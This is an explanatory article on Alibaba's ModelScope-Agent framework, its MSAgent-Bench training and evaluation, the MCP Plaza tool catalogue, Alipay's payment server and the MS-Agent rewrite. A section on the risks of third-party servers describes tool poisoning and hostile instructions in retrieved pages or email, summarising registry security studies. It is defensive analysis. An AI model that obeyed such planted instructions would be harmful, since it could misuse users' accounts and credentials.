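# ModelScope-Agent, MCP Plaza and ModelScope's move into AI agents

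## ModelScope and the agent framework it released in 2023

ModelScope, or Módā (魔搭) in Chinese, is an online hub where developers share and run AI models. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, launched it in November 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. In August 2023 ModelScope released ModelScope-Agent, a software framework that lets a freely downloadable language model operate other programs, for example to generate a picture or renew a server rental. In 2025 it rewrote the framework as MS-Agent and opened MCP Plaza, a catalogue of tools for agents.

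The hub was still small when the framework appeared, with a little over 900 models in July 2023 (Alibaba Cloud, 2023). It grew from 1 million users in April 2023 to 16 million by June 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). By November 2026 it had more than 33 million developers, according to remarks by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, in People's Daily Online's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). The number of models is less certain. ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives more than 170,000 in April 2026, while China Economic Net's *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (2026) gives more than 120,000 seven months later. Either ModelScope removed many models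 in between or the two counts follow different rules. By either figure, the catalogue has grown more than a hundredfold since mid-2023.

Dai and colleagues describe the hub as neutral and non-profit, and it carries models from Alibaba's competitors, including Tencent and Baidu. But Alibaba operates the hub, and parts of the 2023 framework depended on Alibaba's cloud.

### How an agent works, and why open models struggled

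An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Developers can also fine-tune such a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and build products on it (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). By contrast, developers could use OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 only through the company's servers.

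A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and acts on the text it produces. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a schema for each available tool, which gives the tool's name, a description of what it does, and the parameters it takes. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. If it writes a call, ordinary software executes it, and the program adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model writes an answer.

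Using tools is harder for a language model than chatting because software tolerates far fewer errors than people do. A reader will overlook a clumsy line in a poem, but a call with a misspelt tool name fails. *AgentScope* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a separate Alibaba framework, lists what tool use requires: a uniform format for calls, software that can parse the model's output, suitable prompts, and some way of reasoning through a task step by step. The paper, written some months after ModelScope-Agent came out, adds that language models still hallucinated and followed instructions poorly.

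In 2023 most developers avoided the problem by using the strongest closed models. *ModelScope-Agent* (Li, Chen et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the framework, notes that popular agent software such as Auto-GPT and LangChain ran mainly on models like ChatGPT and GPT-4. Open models, including Meta's LLaMA and the Chinese ChatGLM, were still weak at following instructions to use a tool. A few research groups had begun training open models to do this. In the Gorilla and GPT4Tools projects, researchers trained them to call other AI models, and in ToolAlpaca and ToolLLaMA, to call everyday services such as weather forecasts. All four projects used English datasets. Li and colleagues, at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, wanted one framework that handled both kinds of tool in Chinese and English and came with its own training code.

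Alibaba Cloud announced the application, an assistant for the hub's users called ModelScopeGPT, on 7 July 2023, before the framework was public. According to the changelog of ModelScope's *MS-Agent*, which includes the older project's history, the framework's code was first released on 7 August and the preprint on 2 September. The paper appeared that December in the system demonstrations track of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

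### One request through ModelScope-Agent

The instructions that ModelScope published with the 2023 code include a test request for the agent to write a 20-character advertisement for the Vision Pro headset, read it aloud in a woman's voice and make a video.

The agent first chooses which tools to show the model, because a large library would not fit in the prompt. It uses text embedding, which converts a passage into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The agent embeds the request and every tool's description, multiplies the request's vector by each tool's vector, and keeps the three tools with the highest products. For the Vision Pro request, the speech and video tools must both be in the top three, because the model receives only those three tools' schemas. The default library has no writing tool, so the model presumably composes the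 advertisement itself.

Three tools is a tight limit for a request that mixes several jobs, because an agent that needed a fourth would have to find it some other way. The default library includes a tool for finding tools, but Li and colleagues describe retrieval only as the opening step. By default, the embedding came from a service on Alibaba's cloud, so a developer who ran an open model on a private machine would still have sent each request to Alibaba.

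Next, a component called the prompt generator assembles the model's input. This can include the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the three schemas, the conversation so far, worked examples and passages from local documents. The agent finds those passages by the same embedding method. Every model has a maximum input length, so the developer decides in advance which of these to include.

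The model reads the prompt and writes its first tool call, for example to the speech tool with the finished advertisement as the argument. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's text, and the agent runs the tool and adds the resulting audio to the context. The model then calls the video tool and writes a reply to the user. Li and colleagues tried a three-step request of this kind in Chinese and English. They report that the model completed all three steps in Chinese but do not say whether it did so in English.

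Adding a tool takes a few lines of Python. The developer writes a class that inherits from the framework's base class, *Tool*, and fills in a name, a description and a list of parameters, each with a name, a description and a flag showing whether it is required. The developer also writes one of two functions, depending on whether the tool runs locally or on a remote server. The agent can then retrieve the tool like any other. The model needs no retraining, but its only information about the tool comes from this schema, so the wording matters a good deal.

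The speech tool in ModelScope's instructions shows how this can go wrong. It has two required parameters, "input" for the text and "gender" for the voice. The schema given to the model describes "gender" only as the user's identity and lists no permitted values. In the code, "man" selects one voice and any other value selects the other. A model that sent "male" would therefore get the voice meant for women, without an error message.

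### Teaching open models to call tools

The performance of a framework of this kind depends on the model inside it, and most of the work in the paper went into improving that model. Li and colleagues built a training set, MSAgent-Bench, of about 598,000 dialogues, with 532,436 in Chinese and 66,444 in English. GPT4Tools, the largest earlier tool-use dataset in their comparison, has 71,400.

More than half of the dialogues, 329,776, are general instructions that need no tool. Li and colleagues included them so that the model would remain a decent conversational partner. About 211,000 dialogues involve everyday services, 58,000 involve AI models as tools, and 5,000 are questions about how tools work. The dialogues average only 1.31 steps, compared with 4.1 in ToolBench, the dataset used to train ToolLLaMA, so a model trained on them would get much more practice at single calls than at long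 chains of calls.

The training data came partly from existing instruction datasets and partly from gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Li and colleagues generated dialogues by using one copy of the model to simulate the user and another to simulate the agent. ChatGPT also generated many of the tools, and a third copy simulated those tools by producing plausible results. The researchers then discarded dialogues in which the simulated agent had called a tool that did not exist, used parameters missing from the schema or written an invalid request. An open model trained on this data could run without OpenAI, although it had learned to use tools from the output of OpenAI's model.

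Training used a variation on the standard method. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p, and training adjusts the parameters to make the total smaller. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by a weight w:

total loss = − Σ w · log p

In the training loss, the weight is 0 for the user's prompts and for results returned by tools, 1 for the assistant's ordinary replies, and 2 for the important parts of a tool call, such as the tool's name and its parameters. The same error therefore adds twice as much to the loss in a tool's name as in an ordinary reply. The zero weight keeps the model from being trained to write the tools' results itself. The paper doesn't show whether the doubling helped, because Li and colleagues report no model trained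 without it.

### The test, and how far to trust it

For the evaluation, human annotators wrote 360 conversations containing 798 tool requests and 1,261 text answers. They wrote each instruction, then the correct request, and then a suitable answer once they had the tool's result. Ten of the 20 tools had appeared in the training data.

Li and colleagues scored the models in three ways. The first, exact choice of tool, is the share of cases in which the model picked the same tool as the annotator. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of an answer overlaps with the annotator's. The third measure, Argument F1, is their own invention and deals with the arguments of the call. An argument with the right name and the right value is a full match (FM) and earns one point. One with the right name and a wrong value is a half match (HM) and earns half a point. If the correct call has A arguments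 and the model's call has A*, then

recall R = (0.5 × HM + FM) / A

precision P = (0.5 × HM + FM) / A*

F1 = 2RP / (R + P)

For example, the correct call might have three arguments while the model sends four. Two are fully right, one has a wrong value and earns half a point, and the fourth should not be there. The total is 2.5 points, so recall is 2.5/3 = 0.83, precision is 2.5/4 = 0.63, and F1 is 0.71. The extra argument lowers precision but does not affect recall.

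A call with every parameter name right and every value wrong still scores 0.5, even though it would be useless in practice, or harmful if the wrong value were the number of someone else's server. An Argument F1 of 68 therefore does not mean that 68% of the calls would have worked.

| Model | Preparation | Exact choice of tool | Argument F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | two examples in the prompt | 34.82 | 25.51 | 36.70 |
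| LLaMA | fine-tuned | 58.60 | 44.98 | 39.16 |
| ChatPLUG | fine-tuned | 68.29 | 55.12 | 46.45 |
| MSAgent-Qwen | fine-tuned | 87.23 | 68.09 | 51.35 |

ChatPLUG is a small Alibaba dialogue model with 3.7 billion parameters. MSAgent-Qwen is a fine-tuned version of Qwen-7B, an early open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. MSAgent-Qwen appears, at first glance, to have beaten ChatGPT by more than 50 points at picking the right tool.

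The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because ChatGPT was given only two examples, while the other three models had been fine-tuned on MSAgent-Bench, which includes half of the test's tools. Language is another confounder. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores of ChatGPT and LLaMA partly to the large proportion of Chinese test cases, and the two best-performing models were the ones trained mainly on Chinese. It is also odd that ChatGPT, which generated the training data, did so much worse than the models fine-tuned on it. Filtering explains some of the gap, since it removed ChatGPT's mistakes from that data. The fine-tuned models may also have learned conventions the annotators expected, which two examples were unlikely to convey.

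Li and colleagues do not report a score for Qwen before fine-tuning. They think Qwen's lead over the other fine-tuned models may come from its stronger base model, which is plausible, but without that score readers cannot tell how much came from the base model and how much from the training. They also included ten unfamiliar tools in the test to find out whether the skill carried over to new ones, but published only combined figures. They set up an "Agent Arena" where users could vote between two anonymous agents, but the paper gives no results from it.

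Even taken at face value, 87% means that about one tool choice in eight was wrong. If errors were independent, an agent that needed three calls in a row would choose all three tools correctly only about two times in three (0.87³ ≈ 0.66), and some of those calls could still have the wrong arguments. The results are also dated, since all four models are from 2023 or earlier and Alibaba has since released more than 470 open Qwen models, according to People's Daily Online. The table does support a narrower finding that was useful in 2023, which is that with enough examples, a model small enough to run on one good graphics card could learn to write tool calls in a fixed format and get most of them roughly right.

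### ModelScopeGPT and the rented server

ModelScopeGPT was the framework's first real use. A language model acted as controller, passing users' requests to specialised models on the hub for images, speech, video or translation. It could also answer questions about ModelScope from the hub's own documents. Alibaba Cloud offered the service free. Li and colleagues report more than 170,000 requests from 40,000 visits within a month of release, or about four per visit. These figures are evidence of curiosity, and perhaps of some usefulness, but they do not show how many requests succeeded, and Li and colleagues give no figure for that.

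The paper is also vague about how many models the system can use. According to the abstract, it connects to more than 1,000 public AI models, but the description of ModelScopeGPT refers to dozens, and the list of default tools has 13 entries, 11 of them AI models. The largest figure is close to the number of models on the whole hub that summer.

One demonstration went beyond making media. Li and colleagues wrote a schema for an Alibaba Cloud operation that renews the lease on a rented server, and registered the operation as a new tool. When they typed a request to renew a server, the agent selected the tool, wrote and executed the call, and told the user that the renewal was complete. Li and colleagues take this as proof of strong generalisation to unfamiliar tools, but it is one success on an example they chose. The separate score for the ten unfamiliar tools would have been much better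 evidence.

The demonstration matters mainly because renewing a server spends money, whereas a bad picture wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Li and colleagues don't name the exact operation they used, but Alibaba Cloud's current documentation for *RenewInstance* is a reasonable guide to what such a call involves. The caller must supply the server's ID and have enough balance or credit in the account, and a successful call returns an order number. The renewal period is counted in months by default. An account's owner can restrict who may renew which servers, and an optional token stops a repeated request from going through twice. Neither safeguard would stop an agent with permission to renew several servers from renewing the wrong one.

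Li and colleagues do not describe any step where the agent shows the user a tool call and waits for approval before executing it. The framework also put few limits on what a tool could be. ModelScope's instructions for wrapping LangChain tools use the example of a tool that runs commands on the host computer. Li and colleagues address safety in a short ethics statement, where they warn that a customised model may still generate "biased, fake, and unsafe information" and leave the design of specific safety methods to future work.

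## How MCP Plaza lists, hosts and connects tools

A developer who wrote a tool for ModelScope-Agent in 2023 could not use it directly in another agent application, because the tool was a Python class built on that framework. Each new application needed its own connector. In the worst case, M applications and N tools need M × N connectors, so 10 applications and 100 tools need 1,000. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, reduces this to M + N. Each application includes an MCP client, which can connect to any MCP server, and each tool's developer writes one server, a program that offers tools or data through the protocol. The same 10 applications and 100 tools then need 10 clients and 100 servers. The reduction is smaller in practice because few applications need every tool, but developers no longer have to commit to one framework.

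MCP Plaza (MCP广场) is ModelScope's catalogue of MCP servers. ModelScope also runs some of them on its own machines, so users can connect without installing anything.

### What passes between client and server

Alibaba Cloud's *一文带你 "看见" MCP 的过程*, a walkthrough for non-programmers from around spring 2025, shows the messages in a real session as they appear in the developer console. The session connects MCP Plaza to Cherry Studio, a desktop chat application with an MCP client.

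After connecting, the client sends the server a *tools/list* request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, much the same information that ModelScope-Agent gave its model. In the walkthrough, the server offered 21 tools, each covering a different website, and Cherry Studio put them all into the system prompt. The author asked for the latest technical articles about MCP. The model picked the tool for InfoQ, a software news site, and set its "region" parameter to "global", one of two permitted values. The client sent the tool's name and arguments to the server in a *tools/call* request. The server fetched InfoQ's headlines, and the client added them to the prompt so the model could use them in its answer. The tool had no parameter for a search term, so it returned general news, and the first headline was about Docker, a tool for packaging software.

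MCP covers only the traffic between client and server, so each application can choose how the model writes its tool calls. Cherry Studio, for example, had the model put them between XML-style tags. The standard therefore doesn't make a model better at using tools, and the author found that some models called a suitable tool only when the user told them to. It also doesn't solve the problem of long tool lists. ModelScope-Agent retrieved three tools for each request, while Cherry Studio sent every tool the user had switched on, which the author criticised as a waste of tokens.

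An MCP server can run on the user's machine or remotely. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a choice between control and convenience. With a local server, the application exchanges messages directly with a program on the same computer, and the user keeps control of the credentials. A hosted server needs less setup and has a stable address, but the provider controls how it runs.

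### The current specification and its owners

The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, still called it the latest version in September. In earlier versions, the client and server began with a handshake to exchange version numbers and capabilities, then kept a session open. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) has removed both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries the version and capability information, so any copy of a server can answer it without sharing storage with the others. This should make it easier to host many servers, as MCP Plaza does.

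The new version also changes how a server gets a user's consent during a call. The server returns its question in a result marked *input_required*, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to ask users for confirmation before a query deletes data. It is also useful for calls that cost money, but each server's developer decides whether to use it.

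In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up together. According to the MCP project's announcement that year, the fund's board decides on budgets and members, while the protocol's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. Alibaba was not among the founders or the five other backers named in the announcement, although the fund has since reported 97 new members.

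### How a server gets onto the Plaza

MCP Plaza opened in the first half of April 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *魔搭社区模型速递(3.30-4.12)*, a ModelScope bulletin for the two weeks to 12 April, lists the related MCP Playground among its new applications. By 15 April, the Plaza carried Alipay's payment server. Tech Edition's *Chinese tech companies race to expand AI services using new open-standard protocol*, published that month, says the Plaza launched "earlier this month".

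To have ModelScope host a server, a developer submits a configuration for starting it, and ModelScope automatically checks whether the server will deploy. According to ModelScope's guide, quoted in Glama's *魔搭MCP广场部署总结*, a developer's notes on publishing a tool called article-mcp, only configurations that start with the command *npx* or *uvx* can pass. These commands download a package from a public registry (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python) and run it. The developer had been starting the server from a local copy of the code, which would have failed the check, so they planned to publish it on PyPI, with npm as a fallback.

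This rule is sensible for a host that wants to start thousands of programs the same way. It also means the hosted code comes from a registry that ModelScope does not run. A server that cannot meet the rule can still be usefully listed with instructions for running it elsewhere.

ModelScope's own server has tools that generate images and search the hub for models, datasets, papers and other MCP servers, according to Glama's *ModelScope MCP Server*. An agent can therefore use it to look for more tools. Users can try the hosted version on the Plaza, or run the server themselves by adding a few lines with the *uvx* command and their ModelScope access token to their client's configuration file.

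### Connecting a server to a chat application

To connect to a hosted server, the user logs in to ModelScope, opens the server's page and clicks "Connect". In the Alibaba Cloud walkthrough, ModelScope then issued a web address for the user to copy into a client. The address used HTTP+SSE, an older way of carrying MCP over the web. The protocol's maintainers deprecated HTTP+SSE in March 2025, before the Plaza opened, and the 2026 specification's changelog schedules it for removal with at least twelve months' notice. Any HTTP+SSE addresses still in use will eventually need replacing.

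Copying addresses one at a time is tedious, and the walkthrough's author took it as a sign that MCP was still immature. Cherry Studio added a shortcut in version 1.2.9. According to Cherry Studio's *Add ModelScope MCP Server*, users connect the servers they want on ModelScope's website, paste a ModelScope access token into the application once, and click "Sync Server". The servers then appear in Cherry Studio's list. Users sync again after connecting more on the website. They can leave individual tools switched off, which keeps the prompt shorter and limits what the model can do.

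The MCP Playground lets people try servers in a browser before setting up a client. It began in April 2025 as one of many small web applications on the hub. In July, ModelScope launched a new version as a feature of the platform, according to Alibaba Cloud's *魔搭社区模型速递(7.20-7.26)*. Around the same time, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, let users of its own playground import ModelScope's MCP services with one click. MS-Agent, the rewritten framework, can also act as a client.

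### Taking a payment through Alipay

Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, released a payment server with ModelScope on 15 April 2025. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports in *支付宝推出“支付MCP Server”* (2025) that the server handles payments on phones and websites, and that users can pay, check a payment's status or request a refund in ordinary language.

Suppose a developer has built an agent that sells translations for 20 yuan. When a customer agrees to the price, the model writes a call that requests the payment, and the server passes the request to Alipay. The agent then makes a second call to check that the money has arrived, and delivers the translation. If the customer complains, a third call can issue a refund.

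A Huanqiu report from the following day describes the server as a way for agent developers to accept payments. The server must therefore act for the developer as a merchant, and it needs a credential that identifies the developer to Alipay. Neither report covers who stores that credential. It can stay on the developer's machine if the developer runs the server. If a platform hosts the server, the platform has to store the credential or receive it with each request, so the developer has to trust the platform with it.

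The reports also don't specify where a person must approve a transaction. MCP clients usually ask the user before sending a call, though the Alibaba Cloud walkthrough notes that many products allow automatic approval. Asking the user would offer little protection here, because the translation agent's user is the customer, who has an incentive to approve a refund. Protecting the merchant's money would require a limit that the customer can't change, such as a cap on refunds in the MCP server or a rule that the merchant must approve them. In the 2023 demonstration of renewing a server rental, by contrast, the user was presumably also the one paying.

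### What the published counts mean

ModelScope's figures for the Plaza have appeared mainly in news coverage. In *魔搭社区2周年*, Li Wenyao (2025) reported the figures ModelScope gave at its first developer conference on 30 June 2025. China Economic Net reported newer ones during the Wuzhen internet conference in November 2026.

| Date | MCP services | Models | Developers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
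| April 2025 | over 1,000 | – | – | Tech Edition |
| June 2025 | over 4,000 | over 70,000 | 16 million | Li Wenyao |
| November 2026 | over 5,500 | over 120,000 | over 33 million | China Economic Net |

The number of services quadrupled in under three months, then grew by only about 38% over the next sixteen months. In that second period, the number of models grew by about 71% and the reported number of developers roughly doubled. These figures all come from the platform's own rounded counts. The model count is doubtful for the reasons given earlier, and Li Wenyao's article uses both "developers" and "users" for the same 16 million people.

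The Plaza filled up quickly with servers that already existed elsewhere, which may explain the slowdown. New servers kept appearing, however. Glama, an American catalogue, listed 7,675 in Guo and colleagues' 2025 comparison. A year later, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) collected 61,213 entries from Glama for *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. Either ModelScope became more selective than Glama or fewer developers submitted their servers to the Plaza.

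Tang and colleagues also collected 9,421 entries from ModelScope, far more than the official 5,500. Duplicates or withdrawn services might explain part of the difference, but the two counts probably follow different rules. Of the 9,421 entries, 6,400 (68%) passed the researchers' checks, which required, among other things, an accessible code repository containing more than documentation. Across all 17 catalogues in the study, 89% of entries passed. ModelScope's lower pass rate does not necessarily mean its servers are worse, because a working commercial service with private code would also fail.

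A listing is poor evidence that a server is used. Many servers do the same job, and Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail alone. Others stop working. The Alibaba Cloud walkthrough complains of services that were unavailable when called, and proposes that catalogues detect and remove them automatically. The number of calls agents make through the Plaza would be a much better measure of use, but none of the reports behind these counts includes it.

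### The risks of running someone else's server

Text from an MCP server goes straight into the model's prompt. A malicious developer can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. Even if the developer is honest, a web page or email that a tool retrieves can contain hostile instructions. The server may also leak the credentials it holds or have more access than it needs, such as a mail tool that only needs to read messages but can also delete them. A server that was safe when the user installed it can also become unsafe later.

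In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how common such problems are in MCP's official public registry, which is separate from MCP Plaza. The registry had 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan could obtain and scan the code of 14,353. An automated scanner flagged 11.1% of the scanned servers for at least one serious weakness. Because pattern-matching scanners raise many false alarms, Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand, and 56% were real. Correcting for the error rate of each type of finding lowered the share of servers with a serious weakness to about 7.6%.

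Most of these were mundane. The most common by far was a server that accepted network connections without proper authentication. The scanner found no tool poisoning, which suggests that crude versions of the attack are rare in the registry, but the scanner would have missed disguised ones. One person did all the hand-checking, so the corrected figures depend on that person's judgment.

The results on later changes are more worrying for a catalogue. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed while keeping the same identifiers. Much of this was probably harmless, since rewriting a description counts as a change. But the web addresses of 370 servers, or 4.2%, had been redirected to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but a user's client cannot distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record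 tool definitions, so it cannot show whether a tool's description or parameters have changed. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness, perhaps because careless maintenance leads to both. Popularity on GitHub was a weak guide to safety.

Servers on the open internet look worse. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to their owners. Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access to an account. That figure probably overstates the danger, because some servers may use another form of login and others may offer only public information. In a larger group of 640 confirmed servers, 41.6% disappeared within three days. Users who connect through a catalogue's hosted version avoid some of this instability if the host keeps the server running.

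Neither study shows how MCP Plaza compares, and the safeguards that ModelScope documents are modest. The automated check for hosted servers tests whether a configuration will deploy, which a hostile server can pass. ModelScope also scans the code of its own MCP server for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords whenever a developer changes it, but that server is one entry out of thousands. Zhou Jingren, who started ModelScope, told Li Wenyao that creators upload their models themselves and that the platform does not intervene. Applying the same policy to tools would be riskier, because a tool can act on a user's accounts. Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's separate commercial platform, goes further in at least one respect, since Alibaba Cloud promises in *Official MCP Service* to encrypt sensitive data on the servers it hosts.

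Kraishan recommends that clients record a server's host and exact package when the user first connects, and warn the user if either changes. The start commands used on the Plaza make this harder. The developer of article-mcp planned to submit a command that requests the latest version of the package, and the configuration for ModelScope's own server specifies no version. If ModelScope runs such commands as written, a developer, or someone who has stolen the developer's PyPI password, could change what a hosted server does without resubmitting anything to ModelScope.

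## How the framework was rewritten as MS-Agent

ModelScope released the rewritten framework, MS-Agent, in July 2025. According to ModelScope's *Quick Start*, it is also the software behind the MCP Playground.

ModelScope spent a year adding to the old framework before the rewrite. In November 2023 it released AgentFabric, an interactive builder for custom agents. ModelScope described it as an open-source version of GPTs, the custom chatbots OpenAI had launched earlier that month. By March 2024 AgentFabric was running on ModelScope's website.

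Version 0.3, released in February 2024, made it easier to build systems in which several agents work together. That June, a new server component let developers use Alibaba's Qwen2 models, including their tool calls, through OpenAI's programming library, so applications written for OpenAI's models could switch to Qwen2 with few changes. CodexGraph, which followed in August, represents a codebase as a graph, with functions and classes as points and the relations between them as links. An agent can use the graph to look up dependencies before writing code.

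The changelog then has no entries for eleven months, until the first release candidate of MS-Agent. Version 1.0.0 came out on 18 July 2025. ModelScope has archived the old code at version 0.8.0, and developers can still install it under the old name.

### A model that can already call tools

MS-Agent's instructions use a model that can already call tools, so developers don't need to repeat the training that Li and colleagues did in 2023. By default the model runs on ModelScope's hosted service, so developers need an access token but no graphics card.

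ModelScope's introductory example is a short Python program. The developer saves the access token as a setting on the computer, then writes a configuration that lists one MCP server, "fetch", which retrieves web pages. The entry specifies the transport, streamable HTTP, which replaced the older HTTP+SSE. It also gives a web address on ModelScope's servers containing an ID the developer gets from MCP Plaza. The program passes this configuration to the class *LLMAgent* and gives the agent one task, "Introduce modelscope.cn". The model can then call the server to read the site before it answers.

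Adding another tool takes one more entry in the list, with no Python class or schema to write.

With these defaults, both the model and the tool run on ModelScope's machines. The optional memory feature keeps a user's preferences between sessions and sends text to DashScope, Alibaba Cloud's model service, for embedding. MS-Agent therefore still depends on Alibaba's cloud by default, but it also works with models from other providers. ModelScope's own examples for skills use OpenAI's GPT-4.

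For long tasks in 2023, the developer had to decide in advance what would fit in the prompt. Since version 1.6.0, released in March 2026, MS-Agent has tracked how full the prompt is. When space runs out, it removes old tool results and uses a model to summarise the conversation.

ModelScope also supplies ready-made teams of agents for particular jobs. Code Genesis, for example, writes whole software projects with seven agents in sequence. They turn the request into user stories, design the architecture, plan the files, decide what order to write them in, install the required packages, write the code and fix it. Code Genesis starts with the files that others depend on, because a model that writes files in an arbitrary order tends to refer to code that does not exist.

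### Agentic Insight v2

Agentic Insight is MS-Agent's system for deep research, in which an agent searches the web at length and writes a report with citations. ModelScope's *Deep Research* describes the original version, which searches first and writes afterwards, keeping it fast and cheap to run. Version 2, from February 2026, is a complete rewrite for longer investigations.

A lead agent, the Researcher, divides the question into tasks and keeps a to-do list. It hands the tasks to Searcher agents, which can work in parallel, and to a Reporter agent, which produces the report. Each agent has its own tools.

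The agents share their work through files on disk, so the Reporter can open the original notes. If they passed everything along in prompts, each would have to shorten its findings to fit, and details would be lost at every handover. A run that crashes after an hour can also resume from its saved files.

The findings go into an indexed store of evidence, and the Reporter writes from it. For example, if a Searcher saves a passage on battery prices with its source, a reader can follow the reference from a price in the report back to that passage. This makes mistakes easier to find, but the Searcher can still save an unreliable page and the Reporter can still misread a good one.

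### What the benchmark score measures

In April 2026, Agentic Insight v2 scored 55.31 on DeepResearch Bench, which put it fifth overall and second among open-source systems. The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, all written by people with a PhD or at least five years' experience in the field.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, describe two ways of scoring a report. The headline figure comes from RACE, which measures quality. For each task, a language model acts as judge and writes criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following of instructions and readability. It gives each criterion a weight, then scores the system's report alongside a reference report on the same question. If T is the weighted total for the system's report and R the total for the reference, then

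score = 100 × T / (T + R)

A score of 50 is a tie with the reference. Agentic Insight's score of 55.31 means the judge gave its reports roughly 24% more points than the reference reports. The score does not measure how much of the content was correct.

The other method, FACT, uses a model to extract each factual claim and the web page cited for it, then check whether the page supports the claim. FACT would test the evidence store better, but ModelScope advertises only the overall score.

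To compare the judge with people, Du and colleagues had more than 70 annotators with relevant expertise score reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. The judge agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better about 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 68% of the time. So the judge is about as good as another expert, but experts often disagree. Averaged over all the tasks, the judge's scores matched the experts' almost perfectly. But with only four agents, this is weak evidence that the judge can rank systems as close together as the leaders in April 2026, which were within two points of one another.

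The choice of models also affected the result, as the published scores for version 2 show.

| Published | Models | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2026 | Qwen3-Max, Plus and Flash | 49.94 | ModelScope |
| 23 March 2026 | GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-Plus and Flash | 55.43 | ModelScope |
| 25 March 2026 | GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.97 | DeepResearch Bench |
| 9 April 2026 | GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-Plus | 55.31 | DeepResearch Bench |

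The score of 49.94 comes from ModelScope's package page for version 1.6.0. Scores rose by about five points after ModelScope added one of OpenAI's closed models. That model may not account for all of the gain, because ModelScope also moved to a newer generation of Qwen and improved the research system. A run with Qwen3.5 alone on the final system would have separated these effects. The Qwen-only run also relied on a closed model, since Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen3-Max. In the ranking, "open-source" refers to the licence on the agent's code, so the system could place second among open-source systems while relying heavily on a closed model.

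MS-Agent's fifth place is on a leaderboard that has since closed, although ModelScope was still advertising it in July. On 16 April, a week after the submission, DeepResearch Bench announced a new leader, Xiaoyi DeepResearch, with a score of 57.00. Google was about to retire the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so on 11 May the maintainers replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They later said they planned to maintain only the GPT-5.5 leaderboard after 1 June, and that developers would have to resubmit older entries to keep them.

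Newer results are also hard to compare with MS-Agent's. Liu (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, gives 55.25 for a rival Chinese system in September, almost the same as MS-Agent's score, but the two would be comparable only if the same model had judged both.

The same research group has since built a stricter test, *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), which replaces the relative score with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from articles by experts. In January 2026 the best systems met fewer than half of them. LongCat-DeepResearch reached 51.35 in September. A score for Agentic Insight on this test would show more clearly how much of an expert's report it can reproduce.

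### Skills and Agent Hub

An MCP tool lets an agent take an action, such as fetching a page, while a skill gives it instructions for a whole job, such as making a slide presentation in a company's style. Anthropic developed the skill format, and more than 25 agent products have adopted it, according to skills.sh's *Agent Skills Open Standard* (2026). Each skill is a folder that must contain a file of instructions, *SKILL.md*, and may also hold scripts, reference documents and materials such as templates or fonts.

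MS-Agent loads skills in stages to save space in the prompt. ModelScope's *Agent Skills* gives the example of a request for a presentation, with charts, on trends in the AI market. The agent first decides whether the request needs a skill. It then searches the names and descriptions of the available skills, using both embeddings and keyword search, and a language model discards the irrelevant results. The agent then reads the full instructions for only the remaining skills, which might cover data analysis, charts and slides. It opens their scripts and reference files when its plan requires them.

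Next, the agent works out which skills depend on which. The charts need the analysed data and the slides need the charts, so these three run in order. Unrelated skills could run at the same time. If a script fails, a model reads the error message, edits the code and tries again, up to three times by default.

Developers can load skills from their own computer or from a repository on ModelScope. ModelScope also runs a public catalogue of skills. AgentScope's *QwenPaw vs OpenClaw* lists this catalogue among the hubs from which QwenPaw users can import skills. QwenPaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through messaging apps such as DingTalk. OpenClaw is a similar open-source assistant that connects to WhatsApp, Telegram and many other services.

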